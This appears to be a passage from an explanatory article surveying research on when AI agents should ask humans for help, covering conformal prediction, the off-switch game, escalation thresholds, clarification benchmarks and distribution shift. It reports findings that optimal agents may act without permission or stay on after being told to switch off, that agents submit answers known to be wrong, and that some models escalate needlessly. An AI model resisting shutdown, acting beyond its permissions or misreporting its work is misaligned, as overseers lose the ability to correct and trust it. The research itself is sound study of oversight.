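*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. The user chooses a success rate, such as 85%, and a statistical method called conformal prediction determines when the robot must ask for help to reach it. The method works even when the model's probabilities are poor.

Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter.

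1. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds E, for an option not on the list.
2. The model assigns a probability to each letter.
3. The program looks up a cutoff, which it calculated earlier from 400 example situations in which people had marked the right option. For an 85% target, it is roughly the probability that the right option reached or exceeded in 85% of the examples.
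4. The program keeps every option at or above the cutoff. If exactly one is left, the robot does it. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

The refund agent could use the same procedure for a returned coat. If the cutoff were 0.2 and the model gave 0.55 to refunding $142, 0.35 to refunding $130 and 0.06 to refusing, both refunds would remain as options, and the agent would send the reviewer a short question listing the two amounts.

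A worse model has to ask for help more often to meet the same target. In a test of kitchen tasks, GPT-3.5's plans met the 85% target even though the model was biased towards options D and E. It needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for PaLM-2L, the main model in the study.

In another test, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, which the model knew only in part. The target success rate was 75%, and with KnowNo the robot completed 74% of the tasks correctly, against 38% without help. KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps, while a simpler method, which adds up the model's probabilities until they pass a set total, asked at 72% for about the same success. Even so, the person had to answer at least one question in 92% of trials with KnowNo.

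The guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same distribution as the 400 examples, the person answers honestly and accurately, the text describes the objects correctly, and the robot can carry out the step it chose. The guarantee is an average over situations, so a robot could meet an 85% target while failing half the time on a rare, difficult kind of task. It also counts all failures equally, whereas the cost rule would treat a wrong $95 refund as worse than a wrong $20 one.

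Agents easily break the condition about distributions, because their actions at one step change what they see at the next. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that calibrating each step separately gives no guarantee for a whole run. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by calibrating on complete sequences of steps, scored by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step. Other agents can also break the condition. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), researchers calibrated models that answered alone and then showed them unanimous wrong answers from other agents. The options the method kept included the right answer 74% of the time instead of the promised 90%. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) offers a partial remedy by giving more weight to the calibration examples that most resemble the new case. This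 improved results on a benchmark of exam questions, but presumably it helps only if some of the examples are similar to the new case.

### The off-switch game

An agent may know all the facts of a case and still be unsure what the person wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows why such an agent gains by letting the person decide. In the game, a robot's only goal is to do what is best for a person. It is considering an action whose value to that person it doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

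A rational person allows the action only if it is good for them, so a robot that waits for their decision keeps the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. Suppose a regular customer returns a coat two days late. The refund agent estimates a 60% chance that the shop would want to make an exception, which would be worth $30 in goodwill, and a 40% chance that it wouldn't, in which case a refund would cost the shop $40. Refunding at once is worth 0.6 × $30 − 0.4 × $40 = $2 on average, and refusing is worth nothing. If the agent asks, the shop gets the $30 when it wants the exception and loses nothing when it doesn't, so asking is worth 0.6 × $30 = $18 on average.

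The table repeats the calculation for a surer agent and for a reviewer who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.

| Agent's estimate that the shop wants to pay | Pay at once | Ask a reviewer who is always right | Ask a reviewer who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $2.00 | $18.00 | $14.60 |
| 95% | $26.50 | $28.50 | $25.45 |
| 100% | $30.00 | $30.00 | $27.00 |

Asking a perfect reviewer is never worse than paying without asking, but the gain from asking shrinks from $16 to $2 to nothing as the agent becomes more certain. With a fallible reviewer, an agent that is 95% sure does better by paying without asking, provided its 95% is accurate. If the true figure is 60%, the agent gives up $12.60 by not asking and has no way to tell.

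Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the fallible case with a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it has to do, the toddler is a poor judge of driving, and it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch. They also derive a formula for the case where the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

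gain from waiting = σ² × (the person's sensitivity) − |μ| × (the chance that the person overrules the robot)

Sensitivity here means how much more likely the person is to allow the action when it is slightly better. So waiting is worthwhile when the robot is very unsure and the person's decision depends on how good the action is, but not when the robot has good reason to expect a large benefit and the person overrules it more or less at random.

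Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies reduces the value it produces, and that the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. This happens because the robot can no longer identify the best action to propose.

Asking is free in this game, which makes it a special case of the cost rule. If each question costs $5, the agent that is 60% sure should still ask a perfect reviewer, because asking is worth $13 on average and paying is worth $2. The agent that is 95% sure should pay, because paying is worth $26.50 and asking $23.50. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, by Freedman and Gleave, examines what happens when feedback has a cost, the person makes mistakes, or the game has many rounds. In each case, the best strategy can involve acting without permission or staying on after being told to switch off. For example, if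 the person rejects one action with 99 rounds left, the robot may do better to stay on and propose another. Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "switch off" fixes that problem. Freedman and Gleave don't regard all such behaviour as a failure, since a household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be practically useless. They would accept a robot that asks only when it is truly unsure, but Gleave adds that its uncertainty must be calibrated.

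The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In the paper's example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the agent knows which system its code was written for. Old code merely fails on the new system, but new code crashes a computer running the old one. Even with a perfectly rational person, the average payoff is 1 if the agent always asks, and 1.75 if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code.

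If the agent can pass on everything it has observed, nothing is lost by letting the person make every decision. A reviewer who sees the order, the delivery date and the customer's message can decide much better than one who sees only "Approve $45?". But Garber and colleagues also show that limited communication can make an optimal agent defer less than it would with no communication at all, so a one-line summary may not help.

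### The thresholds that models already have

These results are about ideal agents, which compute expected values correctly. Nobody sets a language model's threshold explicitly, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found a way to measure it from the model's behaviour. They tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families (Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral).

The tasks came from records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth dataset, of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, served as a secondary check. The six models tested on it escalated most of its cases.

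Each test had two turns. In the first, the model received a case and usually a "signal", which gave the accuracy of a simple prediction rule for cases of that kind (for example, that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700). The model then made its prediction. In the second turn, it chose whether to implement the prediction or escalate to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran 250 cases per condition and fitted a line through the escalation rates at different accuracies. They used the line to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call the implicit threshold.

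All the models escalated less when accuracy was higher, but their thresholds differed greatly. The last column below, calculated by applying the cost rule in reverse, shows how many times worse than asking a question a mistake would have to be to justify each threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of a mistake, in questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
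| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | no cost is high enough |

A threshold above 100% comes from extending the fitted line, and it means the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right. Model size doesn't predict the threshold, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but the larger GPT-5 model was much less cautious than the smaller one.

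None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the models were given no costs. But a shop where a mistake costs ten times as much as a question needs a threshold of 90%. If it switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini for better predictions, its agent could start acting on claims it has a 60% chance of getting right, at an average cost of $20 each, even though nobody had changed a setting.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by removing the accuracy signal and measuring how often the model escalated. If it escalated as often as it had with a stated accuracy of 90%, they took its self-estimate to be 90%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. The measure is indirect, and a model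 might escalate less without the signal for reasons other than confidence.

An average can hide large errors in an agent's estimates of its own accuracy. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% overall, close to the actual 78%, but it underestimated itself by as much as 38 points on some loan cases and overestimated itself by as much as 27 points on some Wikipedia comments. A company that checked only the overall figure would miss that its agent was asking needless questions about one kind of case and guessing on another.

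### Stating the costs

The obvious remedy is to tell the model how bad a mistake would be. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried this with two models, adding a sentence saying that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating. A model should then act only if its answer is more than 75% likely to be right. They also varied whether the model reasoned at length before answering. The table gives the share of cases in which each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

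| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it could also reason. GPT-5-mini improved with the costs alone, perhaps because users can't turn its reasoning off completely. Both models did best with stated costs and more reasoning together. The conditions with more reasoning used only 50 cases each, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gains of 17 and 22 points from combining the two are large.

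Fine-tuning worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to read the accuracy from the signal, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. They used three of the datasets and six cost ratios from 2 to 50. The trained model made the right choice in 100% of cases on all four main datasets, including the film ratings, which it had not seen in training. Its lowest score on the reworded versions was 98.3%.

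Removing the signal lowered the score to about 84% on the two datasets checked. The model still followed the steps and did the arithmetic correctly, but with a made-up accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At many cost ratios this didn't matter. At a ratio of 50, where a mistake counts as fifty times as bad as a question, the threshold is 98%, so any figure in that range leads to escalation. But at a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, the score was only 48% to 68%.

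This gap matters because nobody tells the refund agent how often it is right about a given kind of claim, such as 91% of the time for late returns. The 100% result shows that a model can learn to multiply two numbers and compare the product with a third, which a few lines of code could do more reliably. The training didn't teach the hard part, which is estimating p. A shop could supply p from its own records by telling the agent how often reviewers had agreed with it on similar claims. That should work for common claims such as late returns, but the shop would have no useful record for a kind of claim it had never seen.

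### Updating the estimate during the work

An agent can also estimate its chance of success more than once during a task. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents for this estimate before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, although the difference was not always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models acting as embodied agents expected near-complete success at the start, lowered their estimates as they worked, and were still too optimistic when they finished.

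*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports a more hopeful result. The models it tested were consistently overconfident, but they were better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't. Developers can partly correct for the overconfidence. If the claims that the refund agent rates at 95% turn out to be right 85% of the time, the software can replace 95% with 85% before applying the threshold, and the agent will ask about the kettle after all.

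Shaikh builds this kind of correction into an agent that decides while still writing its answer. The agent starts from its usual success rate and adjusts its estimate as evidence comes in, mainly the model's uncertainty about each next token. Suppose it normally succeeds 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If it produces a pattern twice as common in failed attempts as in successful ones, the odds halve to 0.75 to 1, and the chance of success drops to 43%. Developers have to learn from past attempts how much weight to give each pattern, because a model can be wrong without showing any uncertainty.

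The simplest version of the rule compares escalating now with finishing the job alone. Its threshold is the earlier q − c/w plus a term for the remaining work, which the agent avoids by handing over. An agent using this version asks too soon, because the rule leaves out the chance that a little more work would settle the matter. In Shaikh's simulation, it escalated 62% of tasks at the first token. A rule that included this chance escalated 40% of tasks overall and got 96.0% right, compared with 68% and 93.4% for the simple rule. The refund agent should likewise look up the delivery date before it asks anyone, since the lookup takes almost no effort and may answer the question. But it should not put off asking until after the payment, which it can't easily take back.

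Shaikh also proves that, at the threshold where acting and asking carry the same loss, poor estimates add at most w times the average gap between the estimated and true chance of success. The agent does worst when it is confidently wrong. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing tasks in the simulation look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The agent also escalated less often, 37% of the time instead of 47%, even though it needed more help. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because the signal does not distinguish those tasks from the ones that are going well.

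In a test with real models, a small coding model could hand its work to a larger one from the same family. On 257 programming tasks, the small model solved 62.3% alone and the large one 80.9%. With a fixed threshold of 50%, the small model escalated 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7%. The pair generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model did alone, because the small model abandoned attempts that were going badly. But the pair may still have used more compute, since the large model has almost five times as many parameters and the count weights both models' tokens equally. The test was a single run with one pair of models, and it didn't include the more elaborate rule that did well in the simulation.

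In all of Shaikh's work, the help comes from a stronger model, not a person. A stronger model is available at once and can take over a half-written answer at any point. A reviewer who received 37% of the day's claims with half-written answers would probably ask for the agent to be switched off. The method may suit the shop better as a first stage, in which a cheap model passes hard claims to an expensive one, which then decides whether to involve staff. The expensive model would need to be well calibrated too, since the stronger model in Shaikh's test also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small model got wrong.

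## Noticing missing information and asking the right question

An agent can use an escalation threshold to decide whether a doubt is worth a person's time, but it first has to notice that it is missing information. Suppose a parcel arrives nine days late and the reviewer tells the refund agent to pay "the usual credit for late delivery". The agent has to notice that it doesn't know the amount. It should then check the staff guide and past claims, to avoid wasting the reviewer's time on a question it could have answered itself. If the amount isn't there, the agent should ask for it directly, with a question like "How much do we credit for a parcel nine days late?", because "Could you tell me more about this claim?" probably won't get the amount.

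### Three kinds of gap

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, call this skill "selective escalation" and built a test of it around three kinds of gap:

| Kind of gap | Example from the refund agent's work | Example from HiL-Bench | Share of gaps in HiL-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | No document gives the amount of the late-delivery credit | A request to count "quick pit stops" doesn't define "quick" | 42% |
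| Ambiguous | "Within thirty days" could run from the order or the delivery | "Countries in the Middle East" could mean several different lists | 36% |
| Contradictory | The returns page promises free return shipping, but the staff guide says to deduct $12 | A request about schools in northern California names southern ones | 22% |

Ambiguous instructions are probably the easiest kind of missing information to overlook. A refund agent can't pay a credit without an amount, so a missing amount will hold it up. But if its instructions don't say when a thirty-day claim period starts, it can count from the order date and finish the claim without noticing the ambiguity.

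### How HiL-Bench works

For HiL-Bench, published in April 2026, Trinh and colleagues took 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks that strong models could usually solve, and had people remove some of the information or make it unclear. Each task has three to five of these gaps, for a total of 1,131. Every gap had to be realistic, prevent a correct solution and have one exact answer that the agent could neither find nor guess. A common default, such as retrying three times, didn't qualify, because an experienced programmer would guess it. The models used for checking had to solve each task at most 5% of the time without a chance to ask, and at least one of them had to solve it close to 90% of the time when given all the answers.

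The agent asks questions through a tool, and another language model plays the person. This second model compares each question with the task's list of gaps. If the question targets one of them, the model returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question".

Most gaps become apparent only during the work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had only the request.

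Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

precision = questions that target a gap ÷ all questions asked

recall = gaps the agent asked about ÷ all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks fifty questions and finds four of them. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.08 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%. A simple average of the two would be 44%. If the agent had found the same four gaps with four questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 89%. In both cases it would fail the task, because a correct solution needs all five answers.

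### The first results

The table shows how many tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, had to ask | Programming, full information | Programming, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

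Much of this drop comes from the need to find every gap. Database tasks have four gaps on average. If Claude had a 61% chance of asking about each one, independently of the others, it would ask about all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would do so at least once 36% of the time, which is close to the 39.3% it scored.

The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one question per database task, so it could hardly have found four gaps. Gemini asked 6.6, but only about a third were on target. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude had pursued the wrong goal or invented information in 20 of its failed database runs. In 8 of those, it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong but submitted it anyway, although it could have asked.

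HiL-Bench has two limitations. Every task contains gaps, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent avoids asking questions when nothing is missing. It also counts a sensible question as irrelevant if the question isn't about something on the researchers' list of gaps, so precision partly measures how well the agent's questions match what the researchers had in mind.

### Training a model to ask

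Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The model gained 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found, but nothing for solving the task.

After training on 120 tasks, the model asked more accurate questions, found more gaps and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests it had learned something general about when to ask. The size of the improvement is less clear because Trinh and colleagues chart the gains without giving numbers, and each test set had only 30 tasks.

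The reward also determines how likely a question must be to find a new gap before it is worth asking. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.55 (0.3 plus 0.25), so the model gains on average by asking whenever it has more than about a 15% chance of finding one. A team with busy reviewers would want a larger penalty.

### Scores in December 2026

The April results no longer describe the best models. On 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with a score of 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33. The margins of error are over four points, so the order of these two models is uncertain. GPT-5.4 scored 9.67.

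The table doesn't label its metric. It appears to be the share of all tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, because GPT-5.4 scores 9% on that measure in the paper. However, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.33 on the leaderboard and 24% in the paper, so the test conditions may have changed. The page's commentary is also out of date, since it still describes Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model.

Even so, the leaders score twice as high as Claude Opus 4.6 on the same leaderboard. With information missing, they now do about as well as the four models tested in April did with full information, when those models solved between 77% and 87% of all tasks. Having to ask may still lower the leaders' scores, because they would probably score higher with full information. The leaderboard table doesn't include Ask-F1 either, so a high score could come from a few good questions or from a great many.

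### Rewarding a question for what its answer adds

Trinh and colleagues' reward depends on a list of gaps that people have to write. An alternative is to measure how much the reply helps a model reach the right answer. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, do this with a copy of the model that stays fixed during training:

information gain = log(probability of the right answer with the reply) − log(probability without the reply)

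In one example, a user asked for a company's operating loss carryforward (past losses that can reduce later tax), but the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for "more context", and the user repeated the request. The trained model asked which period the user meant and learned that it was 2019.

Suppose the fixed copy assigns the right figure a probability of 40% without a reply. If the reply to the vague question raises that to 42%, the gain is about 0.05. If the reply "2019" raises it to 90%, the gain is about 0.81. Training therefore favours the second question.

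Information gain can only reward questions that the model asks, so it does little to teach the model when to ask. Li and colleagues add 0.3 to the reward if the model asks about an ambiguous request and subtract 0.3 if it doesn't. They also subtract 0.3 if it asks about a clear one.

On 1,952 test questions about financial data, the trained model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. An untrained model that could choose whether to ask did so more often on clear requests (41%) than on ambiguous ones (33%). When Li and colleagues trained the model without the bonus for asking at the right time, it asked about only 17% of the ambiguous requests. When they trained it without information gain, it still asked about 76% of them, but its answers afterwards were less accurate.

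Most of the trained model's questions would be unnecessary, because it asks needless questions on 26% of clear requests and only about 16% of the requests in this collection are ambiguous. In 100 requests, it would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, applied a similar reward to customer service, which is closer to the refund agent's work. They trained a small separate model, the clarifier, to monitor an agent's tool calls and ask the customer a question when something seemed to be missing. They had to make the simulated customer strict, because a helpful one reveals the whole goal in reply to any question, so a vague question would get the same reward as a precise one.

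Across five agents, the clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking 1.2 questions per task. A larger, untrained clarifier asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success slightly. Most of the gain came from airline tasks, where success rose by 5.4 points, compared with 1.4 in retail. One of the agents succeeded only 18% of the time even when it had the customer's full intentions from the start, so most of its failures had causes other than missing information about what the customer wanted.

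### Informative questions that change nothing

An answer can be informative without affecting what the agent should do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but doesn't help with the choice, whereas asking about an arrival deadline might settle it. Similarly, if a customer returns a coat within thirty days, the refund agent could learn a lot by asking why they disliked it, but the refund would be the same.

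CLEAT therefore measures a question by its effect on the result. From the same point in a simulated conversation, the program runs the agent several times with the question and several times without it:

value of the question = average result after asking − average result after carrying on

The program trains a small model to predict the value of asking a question, and asks only if the prediction is above zero. It keeps measuring this value during training because the value changes as the agent gets better at using answers or at managing without them.

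Huang and colleagues compared several methods on the same 4-billion-parameter model. The information-gain method in this table is Deng and colleagues'.

| Training | Travel planning | Airline service | Retail service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 23.8% | 20.9% |
| Information gain | 43.8% | 25.0% | 18.0% |
| Reward for the final result only | 42.3% | 24.3% | 27.5% |
| CLEAT | 63.7% | 35.0% | 32.5% |

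CLEAT did best in all three, and in retail, information gain did no better than no training. The team behind CLEAT ran the whole comparison, so the other methods may not have had the best settings. CLEAT also requires replaying the same conversation many times with the same hidden goal, which is possible only with simulated customers.

### Questions people can answer

A question is no use if the person doesn't know the answer. Someone who reports a software bug can usually share an error message, but is unlikely to know the order in which the program's internal components run. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model called CLARITI to fill gaps in bug reports by asking for information that matters to the repair and that the person is likely to have. It asks all its questions before a separate agent starts work.

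| Questions from | Bugs fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI and GPT-5 differed by only three repairs on 250 bugs, so CLARITI's main benefit is that it asked 41% fewer questions. More of its questions were about error messages and visible symptoms, the information the researchers had found to be most closely associated with a successful repair.

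When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than not asking. They conclude that unanswerable questions clutter the agent's context and do harm. That may explain part of the drop, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too little to explain all of it.

### When an answer still helps

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested how long missing information stays useful. In 84 tasks that each lacked some information, the researchers gave it to the agent at a set point in the work. The agent couldn't ask for it, so the experiment measures the value of the information, not the agent's skill at asking.

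The table shows success in at least one of three attempts. A task with a missing goal doesn't specify what the agent should produce, and one with a missing input doesn't specify which data to use.

| Information arrives | Goal, short tool tasks | Input, short tool tasks | Goal, coding tasks | Input, coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
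| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

In the short tool tasks, learning the goal early helped a great deal, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through. An agent can partly make up for a missing input by exploring, but an agent that has built the wrong thing has few steps left to start again.

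Gulati and colleagues' figures mostly contradict their further claim that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. In the coding tasks, agents that got an answer 90% of the way through still did clearly better than agents that got none. The one visible drop, from 33% to 25% for inputs in the tool tasks, amounts to about two of the 28 combinations of task and model. The samples are small throughout, which is probably also why coding agents did better with an input 10% of the way through than with one at the start.

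The refund agent should first ask whether the customer wants a refund or a replacement, because that question is about the goal. If the customer could mean either of two orders, the agent can look at both before asking which one.

### Rules nobody mentioned

An agent can sometimes finish a task without ever running into the gap in its information. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team from CLEAT's, gave agents 48 tasks, each in a complete version and in versions with ambiguous or missing information. It tested five models, each in four programs for running agents, for a total of 20,160 runs. The results below are for the versions with missing information.

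| What was missing | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both | Estimated gain from answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | n/a |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | +24.1 points |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | +9.6 points |
| A rule about what the agent may do | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | +3.2 points |

When agents weren't told the rule, they finished as many tasks as when they were, but broke the rule in every task they finished. If the shop forgot to mention its $100 limit, for example, the refund agent would pay a $240 claim and record it as a success.

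AM-Bench's agents received no replies to their questions. To estimate the gain from answers, Huang and colleagues took each run in which the agent had asked something and replaced its result with the average for the same agent and task with full information. Agents with full information succeeded 76.5% of the time, so the small gain for rules, 3.2 points, suggests that agents asked in only about 4% of runs, not that an answer would have been useless. Improving an agent's questions does little if it sees no reason to ask, so for such rules the shop needs a permission check.

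### The person in these tests

The simulated person in HiL-Bench always knows the answer, replies at once and never gets tired of questions. If a reviewer took forty minutes over each reply, an agent would wait nearly three hours on a task with four gaps that came up one after another. A busy reviewer might prefer one message with all four questions, but HiL-Bench gives a question credit for at most one gap, so an agent trained on its scores would learn to send four separate messages.

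Real reviewers sometimes give wrong answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user is cooperative and accurate, and that they haven't tested noisier replies. Asking a question also exposes the agent to untrusted text, because the reply goes into its context.

There is some evidence that training with simulated users carries over to real ones. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an image-generation assistant with simulated users, some of whom ran out of patience and stopped answering. They rewarded the assistant according to the share of hidden details it recovered. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant helped people match a reference image more closely than the untrained one did, with fewer questions and in less time.

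This is a better test than another simulation, because the participants wrote their own requests and decided when to stop. But they had a reference image to match, so they presumably knew the answers to most of the questions. In other settings, the reviewer may never have heard of a late-delivery credit, or the agent may have to wait until Monday for an answer.

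## Why agents fail to ask for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent escalates when a signal crosses a threshold, for example when its confidence falls below 90%. Developers tune that signal on familiar cases. It may not change in an unfamiliar situation, meaning one that differs from the agent's training or past corrections in a way that affects what the agent should do.

Suppose a customer writes that their $45 kettle caught fire and asks for their money back. The refund agent looks up the order, sees that the kettle is faulty and ten days old, and pays. It is 98% sure that the shop owes the refund, and it is right. But almost any employee would also have told someone, because other customers may have the same kettle at home. The agent doesn't escalate because it is only estimating whether to pay, and the fire doesn't affect that.

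### Being unsure and being in unfamiliar territory

When the agent hesitates between refunding $142 and $130 for a coat, its probabilities show that it is unsure which of two known options is right. Its probabilities can't reflect the important fact about the kettle, because that fact isn't among the options it is considering.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from uncertain predictions in image classifiers. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to call everything a cat or a dog. Given a picture of an airplane, it may confidently answer "dog" because the picture happens to contain the features that separate dogs from cats. It may be unsure about a blurry photo of a cat, although it was built to recognize cats. A system that asks for help when confidence is low would ask about the cat and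 not the airplane.

The usual alternative to relying on the model's confidence is anomaly detection, which measures how far a new input is from the training examples, often using features the model has learned. This fails when the model never learned the feature that makes the input new. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it with dogs. A distance-based detector gave a dog a higher anomaly score than a familiar image about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats, so it treated them much alike. Li and colleagues argue that bigger models and more data don't fix this, because the detector still measures the wrong thing. Their evidence comes from image classifiers, and they accept that such detectors sometimes do reasonably well on standard tests.

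Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the training cases and later ones. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) lists four kinds for agents that use tools: changes in what people request, in the tools, in what the tools return, and in the whole subject area. For the shop, these might be customers writing in a new language, a redesigned payment form, an order system that starts listing the day before the month, and a move into selling concert tickets. One shift can also cause others, as when an agent misreads a date and then looks up the wrong order.

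### The moved coin

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether asking for help lets an agent cope with a distribution shift. The experiments use CoinRun, a video game where a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin.

1. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. It earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise, so "run to the right" worked as well as "find the coin".
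2. They trained a second agent on levels where the coin could be anywhere. This agent stood in for a human expert.
3. They ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with the coin moved. Without help, it tended to ignore the coin and carry on to the right-hand wall. This is called goal misgeneralization, because the agent has learned a goal that matched the real one only in training.
4. At every moment, the agent could ask for help, in which case the expert chose the next move.

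The agent gives each possible move a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Trinh and colleagues tested five signals of uncertainty based on these: the highest probability, the highest score, the probability of the chosen move, the score of the chosen move, and how evenly the probabilities were spread. They used the familiar levels to set the thresholds for asking for help. For example, the agent might ask whenever its highest probability was lower than in 80% of the moments on those levels. They then compared the methods at equal rates of asking, so that no method could do better just by asking more.

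All five signals did better than never asking, with no significant difference between them. But the agent asked too late. It rarely asked when it came to the coin in the middle of the level, and mostly asked once it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there. A refund agent that behaved like this would issue the refund before asking whether it should.

Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, which learns what ordinary examples have in common and flags whatever doesn't fit. It barely beat the five signals when it used the game's images, but did clearly better when it used the agent's internal representation, the numbers its network computes from each image before choosing a move.

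Finally, Trinh and colleagues had the agent ask for help at random moments. Random asking did much better than the five signals and about as well as the better detector. They suspect it helps because the questions are spread across the whole level, so the expert can steer the agent before it goes wrong. That advantage may be smaller in other work. In a refund claim, for example, a random question about the customer's address would not help the agent with the kettle.

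### Did the agent have any idea of a coin?

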